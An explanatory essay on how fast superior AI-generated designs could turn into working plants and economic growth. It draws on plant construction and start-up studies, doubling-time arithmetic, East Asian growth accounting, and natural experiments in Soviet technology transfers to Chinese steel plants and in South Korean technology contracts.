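# How fast advanced AI designs could become working industry: evidence from catch-up growth and plant transfers

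## The gap between a design and a working plant

Economists and engineers have long studied how new production methods spread. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun asking what would happen to industry if AI systems could write far better designs than any human engineer. A design is the full written specification of a product, machine or plant, including blueprints and process instructions. Working capacity is plant that produces saleable goods at or near its rated speed. If someone had a perfect design today, how soon would the first output arrive, and how fast could output grow after that?

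Forecasts differ widely. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, although today's economy would need several years for its first doubling. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes one camp that expects AI to deliver centuries' worth of new technology within months, and another that expects little or no acceleration. If the second camp is right, industry would keep changing at the pace of ordinary construction.

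Epoch AI, a research group, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people on all sides have thought hard about how good AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. Construction begins after development ends, so even with a perfect design, the plant still has to be built.

### From drawings to full output

Suppose an AI system delivers a flawless design for a cement works rated at one million tonnes a year and cheaper to run than any in existence. The process is old and easy to describe. Machines crush limestone and clay and grind them together. A long rotating kiln heats the powder to about 1,450 °C, until it forms hard lumps called clinker. Mills then grind the clinker with a little gypsum.

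Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, divide a process plant project into research and development, project definition, detailed engineering, construction and start-up. Most of the plants they studied were pioneer plants, the first at commercial scale to use a new process. A flawless design removes the need for research and development, which took about two years on average in their sample, and shortens detailed engineering. Project definition, construction and start-up still have to be done.

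**Site and detailed engineering.** The design of a cement works can't be finished until its site is known. The recipe depends on the chemistry and moisture of the limestone in the quarry, the foundations depend on the soil under the kiln, and the layout depends on where the power line, water and railway come in. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, makes a similar distinction in its 1988 guide to contracts for industrial works, between basic drawings, which contain the technical ideas, and detailed drawings, which elaborate them. An AI system could presumably produce the detailed drawings very quickly, but somebody would first have to drill the quarry and test the soil to get the measurements it needs. Skimping on this work is expensive. Merrow and colleagues found that most of the error in cost estimates was explained by three factors: poor definition of the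 site, the novelty of the technology and the complexity of the plant.

**Equipment orders.** The owner of a cement works relies on other firms to roll the steel for the kiln, cut the gears, wind the motors and make almost everything else in the plant, and each firm has its own queue of orders. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an online study of how quickly an automated economy could reproduce itself, gives lead times ranging from weeks for standard machinery to more than a year for specialised items. Large power transformers take two to four years from most manufacturers, according to the trade magazine article *How long does it take to power a data center*. A better way of making cement doesn't shorten that wait unless it lets the plant use smaller transformers.

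**Construction.** *Construction and commissioning*, by the plant builder Linde Engineering, gives the usual order: foundations, steel frame, equipment, pipes, instruments. Much of this has to happen in sequence, because concrete must harden before a kiln can be set on it. Other jobs can overlap, so a sensible manager orders the kiln long before the site is ready for it. The completion date therefore depends on whichever chain of dependent steps takes the longest. If the kiln takes fourteen months to arrive and the foundations take six, halving the time for the foundations does not finish the plant any sooner.

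**Start-up.** Once a plant is built, engineers check that its pipes, pumps and vessels are clean, sealed and dry, then start the plant and test every function. At the cement works, they heat the kiln slowly so that its brick lining doesn't crack, and eventually it produces the first clinker. The plant's latency is the time from the decision to build to this first output.

The ramp-up is the period between a plant's first output and its full rated output. According to the abstract of *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, yields and production rates are low in this period because people do not yet understand the new process well. They can learn faster by running experiments, but experiments take up capacity that could have been making goods. The kiln crew might learn a lot from a week of trying different flame temperatures, but might also spoil that week's clinker. More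 than half of the plants that Merrow and colleagues examined were still missing their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Those plants mostly used new processes, so a copy of a well-understood plant should do better.

### Latency and growth rate

The fact that factories take years to build does not mean that industry cannot double every year. Construction time is a latency, measured in years, while a growth rate is a proportion per year. People often confuse the two when arguing about AI and industry, usually by inferring a limit on growth from the time it takes to build a factory.

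A growth rate is easiest to picture as a doubling time, the time that a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*) to the power *T*. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

Output that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years (ln 2 / ln 1.03). At 10% a year it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 100% it doubles every year. World output now doubles every 20 to 30 years, according to a report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In the report, "explosive growth" means growth of 30% a year.

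| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Suppose a country builds cement plants that each take two years to reach first output. This is realistic, since Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, found an average construction lead time of around two years for new plants in most industries. The country starts one plant now, two a year from now, four the year after and eight the year after that. It gets no cement for two years. Then it has one plant running, a year later three, then seven, then fifteen. If each plant took six years instead, the same series would appear four years later, so a longer construction time would delay the growth in output without changing its rate.

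There is a catch, which is that the kilns and motors in this example come from somewhere else. A country that imports its equipment can start as many works as it can pay for. An economy that must make its new plants with the plants it already has is in a tighter position, because every month that steel and machinery spend on a building site is a month in which they produce nothing. A small model gives the size of the effect. Let the existing stock of plant be able to make, each year, new plant equal to *a* times itself, and let new plant start work *L* years after its makers commit the materials. The growth of the stock today then depends on how large the stock was *L* years ago, and steady growth at a continuous rate *r* has to satisfy

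*r* = *a* · e^(−*rL*),

with a doubling time of ln 2 / *r*. Take *a* = 1, meaning an industrial base that could copy itself in a year. With no delay it doubles every 0.7 years. With a delay of two years it doubles every 1.6 years. With a delay of five years it doubles every 2.6 years, which is to say nearly twice in the time that it takes to finish a single plant. The existing stock goes on starting new plants while earlier ones are still under construction, so several generations are in the pipeline together.

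*The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar result with detailed American data. In one set of runs, a two-year lag on buildings and other structures cuts the continuous growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to seventeen. The lag is the average time a unit of material waits before the plant opens. This is roughly half the construction period, because materials are added throughout construction, so a two-year lag represents about four years of building. The result also depends on two large assumptions, that machines do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

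Ordinary plants already go up in about two years, yet world output takes a generation to double, so building plants quickly is not enough to produce fast growth. Binder attributes this to a shortage of labour. Extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital.

### Design, equipment and know-how

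Technology transfer is the handing over of designs, equipment or know-how, or any combination of them, from one organisation or country to another. In a cement works, the equipment is the kiln, the mills and the control gear. Know-how is the skill of running, repairing and adapting the process. No design contains it, and people learn much of it by practice. For example, an experienced kiln operator can tell from the colour of the flame that the feed has turned damp, but might struggle to write down how they know.

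Designs, equipment and know-how are transferred in different ways. A design costs almost nothing to copy, though UNCITRAL notes that a contract may let the buyer use the drawings only to maintain the plant, not to build another. Equipment has to be manufactured and then shipped by sea or rail. Know-how comes with people who already have it or through training, which takes as long as the learners need.

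Three Chinese steel projects of the 1950s were planned around the same Soviet design but ended up with different equipment and training. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, study the large industrial projects that the Soviet Union helped China build until July 1960, when it abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. Projects at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to include a copy of the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou received the furnace and the Soviet trainers. Tangshan received only the furnace, because the trainers were delayed by translators who were slow to learn Chinese and had to go home before they reached the plant. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, which kept using old domestic equipment.

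A foreign visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he found a modern plant whose workers copied Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapped an enormous amount of what they made. The Taiyuan plant looked new from a distance but was full of 1930s-type machinery. One man's impressions of three plants don't establish how large the differences were or how long they lasted, but they do show that plants that share a design on paper can end up with very different working capacity.

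Buyers of industrial plants have long known this and written their contracts accordingly. Under a turnkey contract, one contractor designs, builds and starts up the plant before handing it over, so the buyer has a single firm to hold responsible for delays and defects. But the buyer may still lack staff who can run the plant. UNCITRAL therefore describes a further type, the "product-in-hand" contract, under which the contractor also undertakes that the buyer's own staff will reach agreed production targets with the raw materials named in the contract. The contractor must therefore train the staff effectively, and is likely to charge more for bearing the risk that the training fails.

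### Why past transfers are a useful guide

Catch-up growth is fast growth in a poorer economy that adopts methods already in use in richer ones. It is the closest historical precedent for a sudden supply of superior designs, because the receiving country got designs it could not have produced itself. Giorcelli and Li recount that the Chinese government of 1949 wanted a modern industrial system but lacked the expertise to build one alone. The Soviet Union supplied blueprints for whole factories, along with machinery and training. Whether such designs come from Moscow or from an AI system, the people on the building site still have to pour the foundations, wait for the furnace and learn to run it.

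Better methods don't necessarily get used just because they exist somewhere in the world. Mali's income per person was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Politics, schooling and trade all contribute to a gap like that, so the comparison doesn't measure how long a factory takes, but it does make it hard to believe that good designs turn into production by themselves.

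In past plant transfers, a small number of people passed on the know-how. According to Soviet foreign-ministry figures, 5,092 Soviet technical personnel worked in China between 1952 and 1959, for a programme whose plants employed 5.5 million workers. Copies of an advanced AI system could advise every plant at once, in the local language. If a shortage of teachers caused much of the delay in past transfers, transfers guided by AI should be faster.

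On the other hand, the designs were already proven, since Soviet planners were mostly duplicating plants that they ran at home. Even so, the newest blast furnaces were so unfamiliar that Soviet experts had to learn to operate them before leaving for China. An advanced AI might design a process that nobody has ever run. The first plant to use it would be a pioneer plant, with the problems such plants have had, so in this respect history may overstate how fast AI designs could become working industry.

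## National growth records: East Asia's catch-up

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong and later China grew for decades at rates few other economies have sustained. They relied heavily on methods already in use in richer countries, so their records show how quickly whole economies have put existing designs to use.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, minus the inputs used up in production. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) calculated inflation-adjusted GDP growth for South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, often called the four tigers. The figure for Japan comes from *Economic Growth in East Asia*, an online table of results by Kim and Lau. For China, *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) gives growth per person, which understates total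 growth because the population also rose for most of the period.

| Economy | Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1966–90 | 8.6% | 8.1 years |
| South Korea | 1966–90 | 8.5% | 8.2 years |
| Singapore | 1966–90 | 8.5% | 8.2 years |
| Hong Kong | 1966–91 | 7.3% | 9.5 years |
| Japan | 1957–90 | 6.7% | 10.7 years |
| China, per person | 1978–2023 | 7.7% | 9.4 years |
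| South Korea, manufacturing only | 1966–90 | 14.1% | 4.9 years |
| Taiwan, manufacturing only | 1966–90 | 10.8% | 6.4 years |

These figures are averages over more than two decades, so growth was faster in the best years. Japan's figure covers both its boom and the slower growth that followed. Even on these averages, the four tigers doubled their output every eight to ten years, while world output now takes 20 to 30 years to double.

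Manufacturing grew faster than the economy as a whole. South Korea's factories produced about thirty times as much in 1990 as in 1966, while its GDP rose a little under eightfold. This was partly because factories could hire people away from farms. Manufacturing employment grew 6.3% a year, which accounts for nearly half of the growth in manufacturing output. A whole economy can add workers only through immigration or by getting more of its own people into work, so the growth of its fastest-growing industry is a poor guide to how fast everything could grow together.

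Growth at such rates rarely lasts 25 years. Pritchett and Summers (2013) find in *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean* that very rapid growth is usually short-lived and ends in a sharp slowdown.

### A model of China's catch-up

Income per person in China rose from 2.6% of the American level in 1978 to 30% in 2023. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues account for this rise with a textbook model of saving and investment, to which they add how quickly the country adopts better methods over time.

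Output *Y* in the model depends on capital *K* (machines, buildings and other lasting equipment), the number of workers *L* and the level of technology *A*:

*Y* = *K*^*θ* · (*AL*)^(1 − *θ*).

In the model, *θ* is 0.5 for China, so doubling the capital stock alone raises output by only about 41%. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before unless more workers or better methods come with it. Households decide each year how much to consume and invest, and rapidly improving technology gives them a reason to keep investing.

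China's technology is a fraction *λ* of America's. In the 2023 version of the paper, three numbers fix the path of productivity: the starting level, the ceiling it approaches and the speed of approach. A path of this kind has the form

*λ*(*t*) = *λ*max − (*λ*max − *λ*₀) · e^(−*ηt*),

where *λ*₀ is the start, *λ*max the ceiling and *η* the speed. Suppose a country starts at 20% of the American level with a ceiling of 60% and a speed of 0.05. The distance to the ceiling then halves every 14 years, so the country reaches 40% after 14 years and 50% after 28. Catch-up is fastest at the beginning, when the country has the most left to copy.

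The 2026 version uses this formula only to test an alternative future. For the past, it uses China's measured total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of capital and labour. With this data, the model closely tracks income per person from 1978 to 2023.

The model's fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the authors attribute about 80% of China's growth per person to TFP, which is an input to the model rather than a prediction. They also chose 1982 as the base year for the productivity comparison to bring the model as close as possible to the income data. The fit does support the narrower claim that, once productivity improves, ordinary saving behaviour can explain most of the rest.

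The model fits investment worst after 2008, when China invested more than the model predicts and gained little from the extra spending. When the authors hold investment at its 2009 level of 44% of output, the model no longer matches incomes after that year, because the real economy gained less from the added investment than the model implies. They suggest that official statistics overstate investment and that local governments borrowed to build projects with low returns.

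The model's projections depend heavily on the level at which China's total factor productivity (TFP) stops catching up with America's. China's TFP was 44% of the American level in 2023, and the authors assume that it will stop at 45%, because catch-up elsewhere in East Asia eventually stalled. China's income per person then reaches 38% of the American level in 2100, and the American economy grows faster than China's from 2034. If China's TFP instead rises towards 70% of the American level, its income per person reaches 72% by 2100, and the American economy doesn't start growing faster until 2055. Productivity settled at 55% of the American level in Japan, just under two-thirds in South Korea and 81% in Taiwan.

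Chinese firms could learn from American methods throughout these 45 years, yet they ended the period with less than half of America's productivity. Far better designs from an AI system would presumably raise the level of productivity that firms could eventually reach. It is harder to say whether firms would also catch up faster, since the paper takes no position on what drives catch-up.

### Capital, labour or better methods?

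In the 1990s economists argued over whether the tigers had become more productive or had mainly added machines and workers. The usual way to separate the two is growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into three parts:

output growth = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + TFP growth.

TFP growth is what remains after subtracting the first two parts. In Singapore, for example, capital grew about 11.5% a year and received about half of national income, so it contributed roughly 5.6 percentage points of growth. Felipe and McCombie (2023) summarise Young's 1995 results in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan are higher than those above because they leave out farming.

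| Economy | Output growth (% a year) | From capital (points) | From labour (points) | From TFP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 9.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Singapore | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Young's 1994 paper shows how large the effort was. Singapore raised investment from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984. In South Korea, the share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from about a quarter in 1966 to three-quarters in 1990. More women took paid jobs in all four economies, and falling birth rates left fewer children for each adult to support. A country can make most of these changes only once.

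Paul Krugman brought this argument to a wide audience in 1994. According to Felipe and McCombie, he compared East Asia with the Soviet Union of the 1950s and 1960s, which had also grown fast by accumulating capital, and predicted that growth would slow as each new machine added less. Crafts (1999) surveyed the evidence in *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis* and largely agreed that investment and demography accounted for much of the growth, and that productivity growth had been somewhat disappointing.

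Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, challenged Young's figures by looking at prices. If Singapore had added that much capital without becoming more productive, the return on capital should have fallen sharply. Young's data implied a fall from 37% in the mid-1960s to 13% in the mid-1980s, but Hsieh found that market returns had stayed roughly constant. Using wages and returns instead of quantities of labor and capital, Hsieh estimated that annual TFP growth was more than two percentage points higher than Young's figure for Singapore and one point higher for Taiwan. For South Korea and Hong Kong, the two methods gave similar results.

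Fernald and Neiman (2011) later reconciled most of the difference for Singapore, largely in Young's favour. The government gave some firms cheap capital and low taxes, and Hsieh's figures on returns covered only firms without these privileges. The favoured firms, which received much of the foreign investment, raised output by nearly 10% a year while their measured technology slightly declined. Foreign companies apparently brought in a lot of equipment without helping Singapore use it more efficiently.

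Felipe and McCombie also discuss a 1999 reply by Nelson and Pack, who objected to the method itself. Nelson and Pack argued that East Asian firms had put great effort into learning to use foreign technology, and that this learning made so much investment worthwhile. They also pointed out that new technology often saves labour, which keeps capital's share of income high, so growth accounting credits capital with too much of the growth. Felipe and McCombie tried correcting for this. If machines are very poor substitutes for workers, South Korea's TFP growth doubles from 1.8% to 3.6% a year, but if they are fairly good substitutes, it barely changes. The correction also raises the figures for rich countries, so the tigers still don't stand out.

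The more basic difficulty is that investment and better methods depend on each other. The economist Richard Nelson compared growth accounting to calculating what percentages of a cake come from the flour and from the baker's skill. If capital accounts for three-quarters of growth, it doesn't follow that growth would have been three-quarters as fast without new technology, since few people would keep buying machines no better than the old ones.

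TFP's share of China's growth depends heavily on the accounting method. TFP grew 3.05% a year, which is about 40% of growth per person by Young's method. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues get 80% from the same numbers because they also attribute to TFP the investment that it made worthwhile. Their method better explains why people invested, while Young's gives a better measure of how much they had to build. Both matter for how fast new designs become industry, because even when a design makes a new steelworks profitable, someone still has to pay to build it.

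### The investment limit

A simple formula gives the rate at which an economy can build up its capital. Let *s* be the share of output that it invests, *v* the capital-output ratio (the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output) and *δ* the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Annual investment is *sY* and annual wear is *δK*, so the capital stock changes by *sY* − *δK*. Dividing by *K*, and using *v* = *K*/*Y*, gives

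growth of capital = *s*/*v* − *δ*.

If *v* stays constant, output grows at the same rate as capital. In an economy that invests 40% of its output, has capital worth three years' output and loses 5% of that capital each year, capital grows at 0.40/3 − 0.05, or 8.3% a year, and doubles in 8.7 years. This is close to the tigers' growth rate, and it shows why even very high saving did not get them to 20% a year.

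Growth of 50% a year would require *s*/*v* to be 0.55. With a capital-output ratio of 3, the economy would have to invest 165% of its output, which is impossible without enormous imports. Making machines last forever would raise growth only from 8.3% to 13.3%. The capital-output ratio therefore has to fall. Several combinations of values would work in theory.

| Investment share | Capital-output ratio | Depreciation | Growth per year |
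|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 5% | 21.7% |
| 56% | 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 0.73 | 5% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.45 | 5% | 50% |

At an investment share of 40%, the capital stock would have to produce output equal to its own value in under nine months, instead of three years. Better designs could make plants cheaper to build, or get more output from a plant of the same cost, for instance by letting it run overnight without staff. Halving the capital needed for each unit of output more than doubles the growth rate, because depreciation stays at 5%. But old plants keep their old ratio of capital to output until someone rebuilds them, and the capital stock also includes houses and roads, which better machine tools don't improve. Rapid progress might also raise depreciation by making recent plants obsolete.

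The formula assumes that investment becomes working capacity at once. If every plant opened a year after its owner paid for it, growth in the first example would fall only from 8.3% to about 7.4%. At 50% growth with the same delay, this year's new plants are funded from last year's output, which was a third smaller, so with 40% investment the capital-output ratio would have to be about 0.48 instead of 0.73. Construction delays would therefore be a much more serious obstacle to an economy trying to double every two years than they were to the tigers.

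### Countries that did not catch up

Looking only at the tigers is likely to overstate the value of foreign designs, because the tigers were unusually successful. Collins and Bosworth (1996), in a paper also called *Economic Growth in East Asia*, found that output per person grew more than 4% a year in China and the major East Asian economies between 1960 and 1994, compared with 2.7% in industrial countries and less than 2% in other developing countries. Those other developing countries therefore fell further behind, even though much of the world's technology was also available to them in textbooks and in machines for sale.

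The record has improved since the mid-1990s, but slowly. *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (Parello and Venturini, 2025) cites an estimate that poor countries now catch up with rich ones at 0.7% a year, a rate that halves the proportional income gap in about a century. The economist Robert Barro's "iron law" of 2%, an older rule of thumb, implies about 35 years, but it mostly describes how countries approach their own long-run income level, which may be far below that of the richest.

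Parello and Venturini also ask why some countries benefit from foreign technology and others don't. In their model, a firm has to pay to adapt a foreign method before using it, and the cost rises the further its country lags behind the leading one. Using data on 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, they find that countries with less than roughly a quarter of America's capital per worker gain little from American advances. If a similar threshold applied to AI designs, they would be least useful in the poorest countries, where people need them most.

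It can't be a strict rule, however. China's income per person was only 2.6% of America's in 1978, so its capital per worker was almost certainly far below a quarter, and it still caught up faster than nearly any other country. Countries with little capital often have weak schools or unstable governments as well, so it is hard to tell which of these is holding them back.

A forecaster who takes 8% growth as the normal result of receiving good designs is relying on the most successful cases. Those cases may still be a reasonable comparison for AI designs, because the companies that first use such designs will probably build in countries that already have engineers, power grids and plenty of savings. Most of the countries that failed to catch up lacked these.

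### A model with a fixed lag

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models what would happen to poorer countries if AI made the leading economies grow much faster. The model treats production as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or welding a joint. Firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper, firms automate more tasks and growth rises.

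Poorer countries follow the same path some years later, because their wages are lower and their machines cost more to finance and run. If the cost of machines halves every *h* years, and the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is *R* times less favourable in the poorer country, the lag is

*D* = *h* · log₂ *R*.

A tenfold disadvantage and a halving time of three years give a lag of about ten years. Latham-Proença also uses historical estimates for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Slow adopters also then used new technologies less intensively, so Latham-Proença adds a few years to get a lag of ten years.

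In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. A poorer country that gets the same boost ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had with no delay, because it misses the equivalent of 16 extra percentage points of growth a year for ten years. That ratio then stays constant. The 18% is an assumption from an earlier model of full automation, shown in the third row of the table above. If machines take over only half of the tasks people now do, growth peaks at 7.7%, slower than Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore grew with human workers.

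The weakest assumption is that every country completes the same transition. In an exchange published by Coefficient Giving, Rasmus Andersen, who writes about growth after advanced AI, objects that most countries did not follow the leaders with a fixed lag, and many never finished adopting electricity or modern computing. Andersen adds that the successful ones used low wages to break into export markets and reinvested the earnings, which might no longer be possible if AI automates those jobs. Latham-Proença concedes that the fixed lag is probably too optimistic. It may be a reasonable guide to how long a capable country takes to follow, but it is little help in predicting whether a struggling one will.

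### What national growth rates leave out

National statistics are good evidence of what people, savings and schools achieved together, but not of a physical limit on growth. Even when Singapore invested 47% of its output, more than half went to other uses, mostly the needs and wants of its people. South Korea had to wait for children to finish school before its workforce became better educated. Both constraints would be weaker in an economy run by machines, so it might grow much faster than the East Asian tigers did.

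It might also face limits that the tigers did not, because they could import machines and export their products, which the world as a whole cannot do.

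## Natural experiments: blueprints, machines and training

National growth figures mix the effect of foreign designs with the effects of saving, schooling and government policy. Comparing individual factories gives a cleaner test, because some received foreign help while very similar ones did not.

Looking only at successful transfers would be misleading. Able managers are good at finding foreign partners, and governments like to send new machines to their most promising plants, so the factories that receive help would probably have done better than others without it. In other words,

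gap between recipients and others = effect of the transfer + gap that would have existed anyway.

A natural experiment is an accident that makes the last term small. If two similar factories order the same machines and one shipment sinks on the way, the unlucky factory shows roughly what would have happened to the lucky one without the machines. Economists usually compare changes in output, because one factory may have been larger to begin with. Suppose output rises from 100 to 130 at the lucky factory and from 100 to 115 at the unlucky one. The machines then account for 15 of the 30 points, as long as both factories would otherwise have grown equally fast. Nobody can observe that directly, but it is a reasonable assumption if the two had grown at the same rate for several years before the accident.

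### The 156 Projects

The 156 Projects were industrial complexes that the Soviet Union agreed to help China build in the 1950s. The name comes from an early plan, and the two governments later settled on 139. Giorcelli and Li put the projects' combined value at nearly 46% of China's GDP in 1949. An average project had about nine plants and 40,000 workers, and planners allowed 5.6 years to complete it. The average project started in 1955, so even on schedule it might not have been finished when Soviet aid stopped in July 1960.

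Machines and experts almost always arrived late in China. Soviet factories had to make the equipment to order, often without enough capacity, and the pressure led to accidents. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed machines before delivery. Experts were also scarce.

China needed steel immediately, so it equipped the new plants with old Chinese machines, intending to replace them when the Soviet ones arrived. All 304 plants in the 20 steel projects were therefore already running when Soviet aid stopped. By then, 98 had received both Soviet machines and Soviet training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

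The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan shared a design but fell into different groups. Baotou got the furnace and the training, Tangshan got only the furnace, and Taiyuan got neither. Chinese engineers had started all three plants with old electric furnaces that had stood unused in factories around Qingdao, on the coast. After the fire that destroyed Taiyuan's blast furnace, Soviet officials promised to build another once their factory was working again, but relations between the two countries broke down first. An observer could not have predicted from the original plans which of the three plants would do best.

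Chinese officials could not easily send whatever arrived to their best plants, though they would probably have liked to. Each plant was a copy of a particular Soviet one, so its machines were of little use elsewhere. The experts knew how to operate specific machines, and their translators knew the vocabulary of a specific project.

Giorcelli and Li also checked whether the three groups of plants were alike before the Soviet help was due. In the year before, their average output differed by less than half a per cent. They had similar numbers of engineers and workers, were about as far from coal, and expected equipment of similar value at about the same time. Their output had also followed the same trend for the previous five years.

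### What machines and training each added

The plants that received only machines gained surprisingly little. For the first two years, they produced no more steel than plants with old Chinese equipment, probably because their workers struggled to operate the new machines. Their advantage then grew to 12.0% seven years after delivery, before slowly shrinking. After 20 years, it was no longer statistically significant.

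Training made a difference sooner, and its effect lasted. Within two years, plants that received machines and training produced 7.9% more than plants that received only machines. The gap grew to 19.1% after 20 years and 48.7% after 40. Plants in all three groups used similar numbers of workers and amounts of coke and iron, so those with training got more steel from similar inputs.

Soviet experts taught workers to take regular samples of molten iron, which cut the time to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a bad batch while making it. The experts also taught engineers to service equipment before it broke down. Plants that received the training had fewer unexpected stoppages, scrapped less steel and used less coke for each tonne of good metal.

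Training also helped plants replace the Soviet equipment when it became obsolete. By the late 1960s, steelmakers abroad were adopting continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs instead of pouring it into separate moulds. Twenty years after the transfer, trained plants were 78 percentage points more likely to use this method than plants that had received only machines. The plants that had received only machines upgraded no more often than those that had received nothing. Part of the Soviet training had encouraged plants to set up their own research laboratories, and many trained plants also opened schools for technicians.

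The 48.7% gain after 40 years is a poor guide to how quickly a plant can start working from a given design, because much of it came from plants adopting later technologies that were not in the Soviet blueprints. The results for the first seven years are more relevant, and the differences in those years are much smaller.

The pattern also holds outside steel. Across all the industries the projects covered, firms that had received both machines and training had 41.5% higher value added in 1985. Firms that had received only machines did no better than those that had received neither.

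### Doubts about the steel results

Managers in China's command economy had reasons to exaggerate their output, because the state set targets and rewarded them for meeting those targets. But Giorcelli and Li rely on internal reports, which other people in the industry checked, and on tonnages, which the state-owned customers receiving the steel could also check. Customers rejected less of the trained plants' steel, and those plants had smaller unsold stocks, so the extra output was probably real and useful.

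Before the transfers, however, the plants' reported output varied very little, with a standard deviation of about 3% of the average. Giorcelli and Li suggest that this was because the plants all used the same sort of Chinese equipment. Managers may also have reported figures close to their targets. If so, the similarity of the three groups before the transfers is weaker evidence that they were comparable.

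Central planning may also have limited the gains from the new machines. A private steelmaker with a better furnace would buy more ore and coke and hire more workers. Chinese planners gave plants with Soviet furnaces no more of these inputs than other plants, so those with Soviet furnaces could raise output mainly by wasting less. The peak gain of 12% from machines alone might have been much larger in a market economy. On the other hand, a private firm that couldn't operate its new furnace might have gone bankrupt, whereas all 304 plants were still open in 2000.

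The training dates are puzzling. On average, the plants counted as trained had expected their experts in 1958 or 1959, for a planned stay of three years. Many should therefore have been only partly trained by July 1960, yet Giorcelli and Li describe just nine as still in training, with 32 to 35 months completed. Even Baotou, where the experts arrived in 1958, can't have had the full three years. Either some visits were shorter than planned or some of the recorded dates are wrong. The training effect is therefore an average over plants that may have received quite different amounts of training.

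The experts also taught more than how to run a furnace. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, while supervisors learned planning, statistics and quality control. In 1957, fewer than 35% of engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school, so some of the benefit may have come from general education. A workforce that already had this background would presumably need less training and might also get more out of machines alone.

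Versions of the paper differ on whether the advantage from machines faded. In an early version, Giorcelli and Li reported that Soviet technology had large and lasting effects, which training increased further. In the 2022 version, they described the effects of machines alone as short-lived. The benefit of training appears in every version, so it deserves more confidence than the exact estimates of how plants that received only machines performed over time.

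### South Korea's technology contracts

South Korea's firms were privately run and could buy equipment abroad. In late 1972 its government launched the Heavy and Chemical Industry Drive to expand steel, chemicals, machinery, electronics and transport equipment. It ended in 1979 after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee. For *Industrialization and the Big Push* (2026), Choi and Shim collected 1,634 contracts that Korean firms signed between 1970 and 1982 to acquire foreign technology, mostly from Japan and the United States.

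About 95% of the contracts were for blueprints or training, and the rest were licences. Korean firms bought the equipment separately, at home or from other foreign suppliers. The foreign seller had to make sure the Korean firm could produce a particular product at an agreed quality by an agreed date. These contracts therefore resembled the product-in-hand contracts that UNCITRAL describes. In one case, the Japanese chemical company Mitsui Toatsu supplied blueprints to the Korean firm Kolon, sent engineers to Korea and let Korean workers practise at its plants in Japan. Kolon bought the equipment from an American company.

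To estimate the effect of these contracts, Choi and Shim looked for deals that the Korean government had approved but the foreign partner then cancelled. Some foreign firms had gone bankrupt, while others had changed their management or suddenly demanded new terms. Choi and Shim left out cancellations by the Korean side, since a firm that cancels because it has run out of cash would probably have done badly anyway. They then matched each Korean firm whose deal was cancelled with up to three firms in the same region and industry whose contracts from the same year went ahead. The matched firms had similar assets and had been growing at similar rates.

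Seven years later, sales were 61% higher at firms whose contracts went ahead than at the matched firms whose contracts fell through. Revenue productivity (revenue relative to the combined input of capital and labour) was 101% higher. Both effects built up over the seven years.

| Years after adoption | Effect on sales | Effect on revenue productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% |
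| 2 | 24% | 26% |
| 3 | 36% | 26% |
| 4 | 66% | 64% |
| 5 | 59% | 48% |
| 6 | 71% | 95% |
| 7 | 61% | 101% |

The effect on sales rose for four years and then levelled off. The records give only the year each contract was signed, so those four years probably include installing production lines as well as learning to run them. A large plant could take longer. The steelmaker POSCO, for example, signed its first contract with Japan's Nippon Steel in 1968 and began production in 1973.

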